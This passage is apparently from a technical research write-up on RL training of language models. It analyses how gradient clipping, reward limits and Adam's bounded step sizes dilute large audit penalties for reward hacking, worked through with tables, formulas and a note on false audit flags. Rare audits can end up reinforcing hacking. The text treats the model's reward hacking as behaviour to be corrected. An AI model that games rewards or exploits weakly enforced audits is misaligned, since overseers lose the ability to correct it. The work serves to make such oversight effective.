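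| Batch | Solving, hacking before the clip | Length | Solving, hacking after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catch | +0.8, +0.2 | 0.82 | +0.8, +0.2 |
| Full audit | +0.8, −0.55 | 0.97 | +0.8, −0.55 |
| One catch, penalty of 100 | +0.8, −2.68 | 2.80 | +0.29, −0.96 |
| One catch, penalty of 1,000 | +0.8, −28.6 | 28.7 | +0.03, −1.00 |

With a penalty of 100, the batch loses nearly two-thirds of its signal for solving problems. If 23% of batches contain one catch and the rest none, clipping shrinks the average push on hacking from −0.46 to −0.07.

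Rarer audits make the result worse. At an audit probability of 0.2%, which corresponds to a penalty of 1,000, about 2.6% of batches would contain a catch. The average push after clipping would be +0.17, so training would reinforce hacking. Averaging the gradient over more responses before clipping reduces the damage, because each catch then makes up a smaller part of the total.

### Adam's limit on a single step

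Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate, α. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how much of each old average remains after an update.

Take a weight whose gradient was zero until a penalty produces a gradient of size G. The first average becomes (1 − β₁)G and the second (1 − β₂)G², so the size of the step is

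α (1 − β₁)G / √((1 − β₂)G²) = α (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂).

G cancels, so a penalty of 1,000 moves this weight no further than a penalty of 2. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) give this value as the upper bound on a step, reached only when all earlier gradients were zero. The bound is about 3.2 learning rates with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which Li and colleagues used in Countdown-Code. With their LeetCode settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, it is one learning rate.

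Momentum then continues to move the weight. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes this effect for gradients that are usually zero, where the optimizer goes on making updates without any new information. Each further step is β₁/√β₂ times the last, or about 0.9 times, so the total movement is

α (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) × 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂).

This is about 32 learning rates for the Countdown-Code settings and 10 for the LeetCode ones.

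These figures ignore Adam's bias correction, which compensates for starting both averages at zero. Including it lowers the bound on the first step early in a run. With a fresh optimizer, the bound at the last update of a 40-step training run is about 0.9 learning rates with the Countdown-Code settings (update 80) and about 0.6 with the LeetCode settings (update 40).

### Weights with earlier gradients

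Few weights in a language model have gradients of exactly zero. The table shows the size of the first step, as a multiple of the learning rate, for a weight whose earlier gradients had a typical size but averaged zero.

| Penalty's gradient relative to the usual size | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 1.00 |

Increasing a penalty clearly increases its effect up to about ten times the usual size, but increasing it beyond a hundred times the usual size adds almost no further effect.

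A large penalty also makes later steps smaller, because the average of squared gradients stays high. After a gradient 100 times the usual size, ordinary steps for that weight shrink to about 30% of their former size with β₂ = 0.999 and 10% with β₂ = 0.99. They can take hundreds of updates to recover. This slows both task learning and the reinforcement of uncaught hacks.

Adam does less damage when catches are regular, because its average of squared gradients then stays fairly steady and it divides each weight's gradient by about the same number every time. In the gradient-clipping example with the clip removed, a weight that affects only hacking has a gradient of +0.2 in most batches and −2.68 in the 23% with a catch. The average is −0.46 and the root mean square is 1.3, so the weight moves against hacking by about 0.36 learning rates per update. Under a full audit, it would move by a full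 learning rate.

Kingma and Ba call this kind of ratio a signal-to-noise ratio, and they consider smaller steps desirable when the gradient is uncertain. Adam seems more likely to slow the correction from a scaled penalty than to reverse it, as long as its running average of squared gradients covers several catches. That average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates with β₂ = 0.999 and the last 100 with β₂ = 0.99.

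### Insensitivity to reward scale

Fontana and colleagues prove a related result for AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor scales the centered advantages and their gradients by that factor. Adam's average gradient and the square root of its average squared gradient also scale by that factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

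The proof assumes that the objective has no term holding the model close to a reference model and that the small constant in Adam's denominator is negligible. That constant is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement learning programs use 10⁻⁵. The result covers methods without a learned value function, so it doesn't conflict with A2C's failure on enlarged rewards.

The size of an audit penalty still matters relative to the other rewards. Scaling has no effect only when the same factor applies to every reward from the start of training. Multiplying both the pass reward and the penalty by ten changes nothing, but raising the penalty from 2 to 100 while a pass still earns 1 changes the balance between them.

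The result suggests that dividing all rewards by ten could avoid the fixed limits. An honest solution would then earn 0.1 and a caught hack −9.9, which fits within OpenRLHF's default range. The gradient of a batch with one catch would shrink from 2.80 to 0.28, below the clipping limit, and Adam would restore the usual step size. The trainer would have to reduce any reference-model term by the same factor. This scaling also removes the protection that the limits provide, and it still needs to be tested with real audit penalties.

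### Keeping the penalty without losing the protection

The limits protect training from faulty rewards, such as a score of −1,000,000 from a broken test program. Van Hasselt and colleagues also warn that one large update can move a neural network's weights to a region with high error.

If the audit in the running example wrongly flagged 5% of honest solutions, it would produce about 0.12 false catches per batch alongside 0.26 true ones, so nearly a third of the penalties of 100 would fall on honest work. A reward limit of −10 would reduce these mistaken penalties, but it would reduce the correct ones just as much.

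The safest way to keep a penalty's effect is to audit more often and use smaller penalties. To fit the scaled penalty within a limit of −10, the trainer would need an audit probability of about 18%, or 23 audits per batch instead of two or three.

The trainer can exempt the audit penalty from the reward limit without running extra audits, by clipping the rest of the reward before subtracting the penalty. The program can still guard against faulty values by rejecting any penalty other than 0 or F/p, the only two possible values for a given audit probability p. The trainer can also compute the audit's gradient separately and add it after clipping the rest of the gradient, but Adam would still compute its step from the sum.

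Logging would show how much of each penalty reaches the policy. For every caught hack, the trainer could record the reward after clipping, the final advantage, the factor by which clipping shrank the batch's gradient, and the change in the response's log-probability after the update. Hugging Face's trainer already reports the average share of clipped policy and value updates, and OpenRLHF reports the gradient norm. But averages can hide a rare penalty, since one caught hack is only 0.4% of a batch of 256. A separate entry for that hack would show that its reward had been clipped from −99 to −10.
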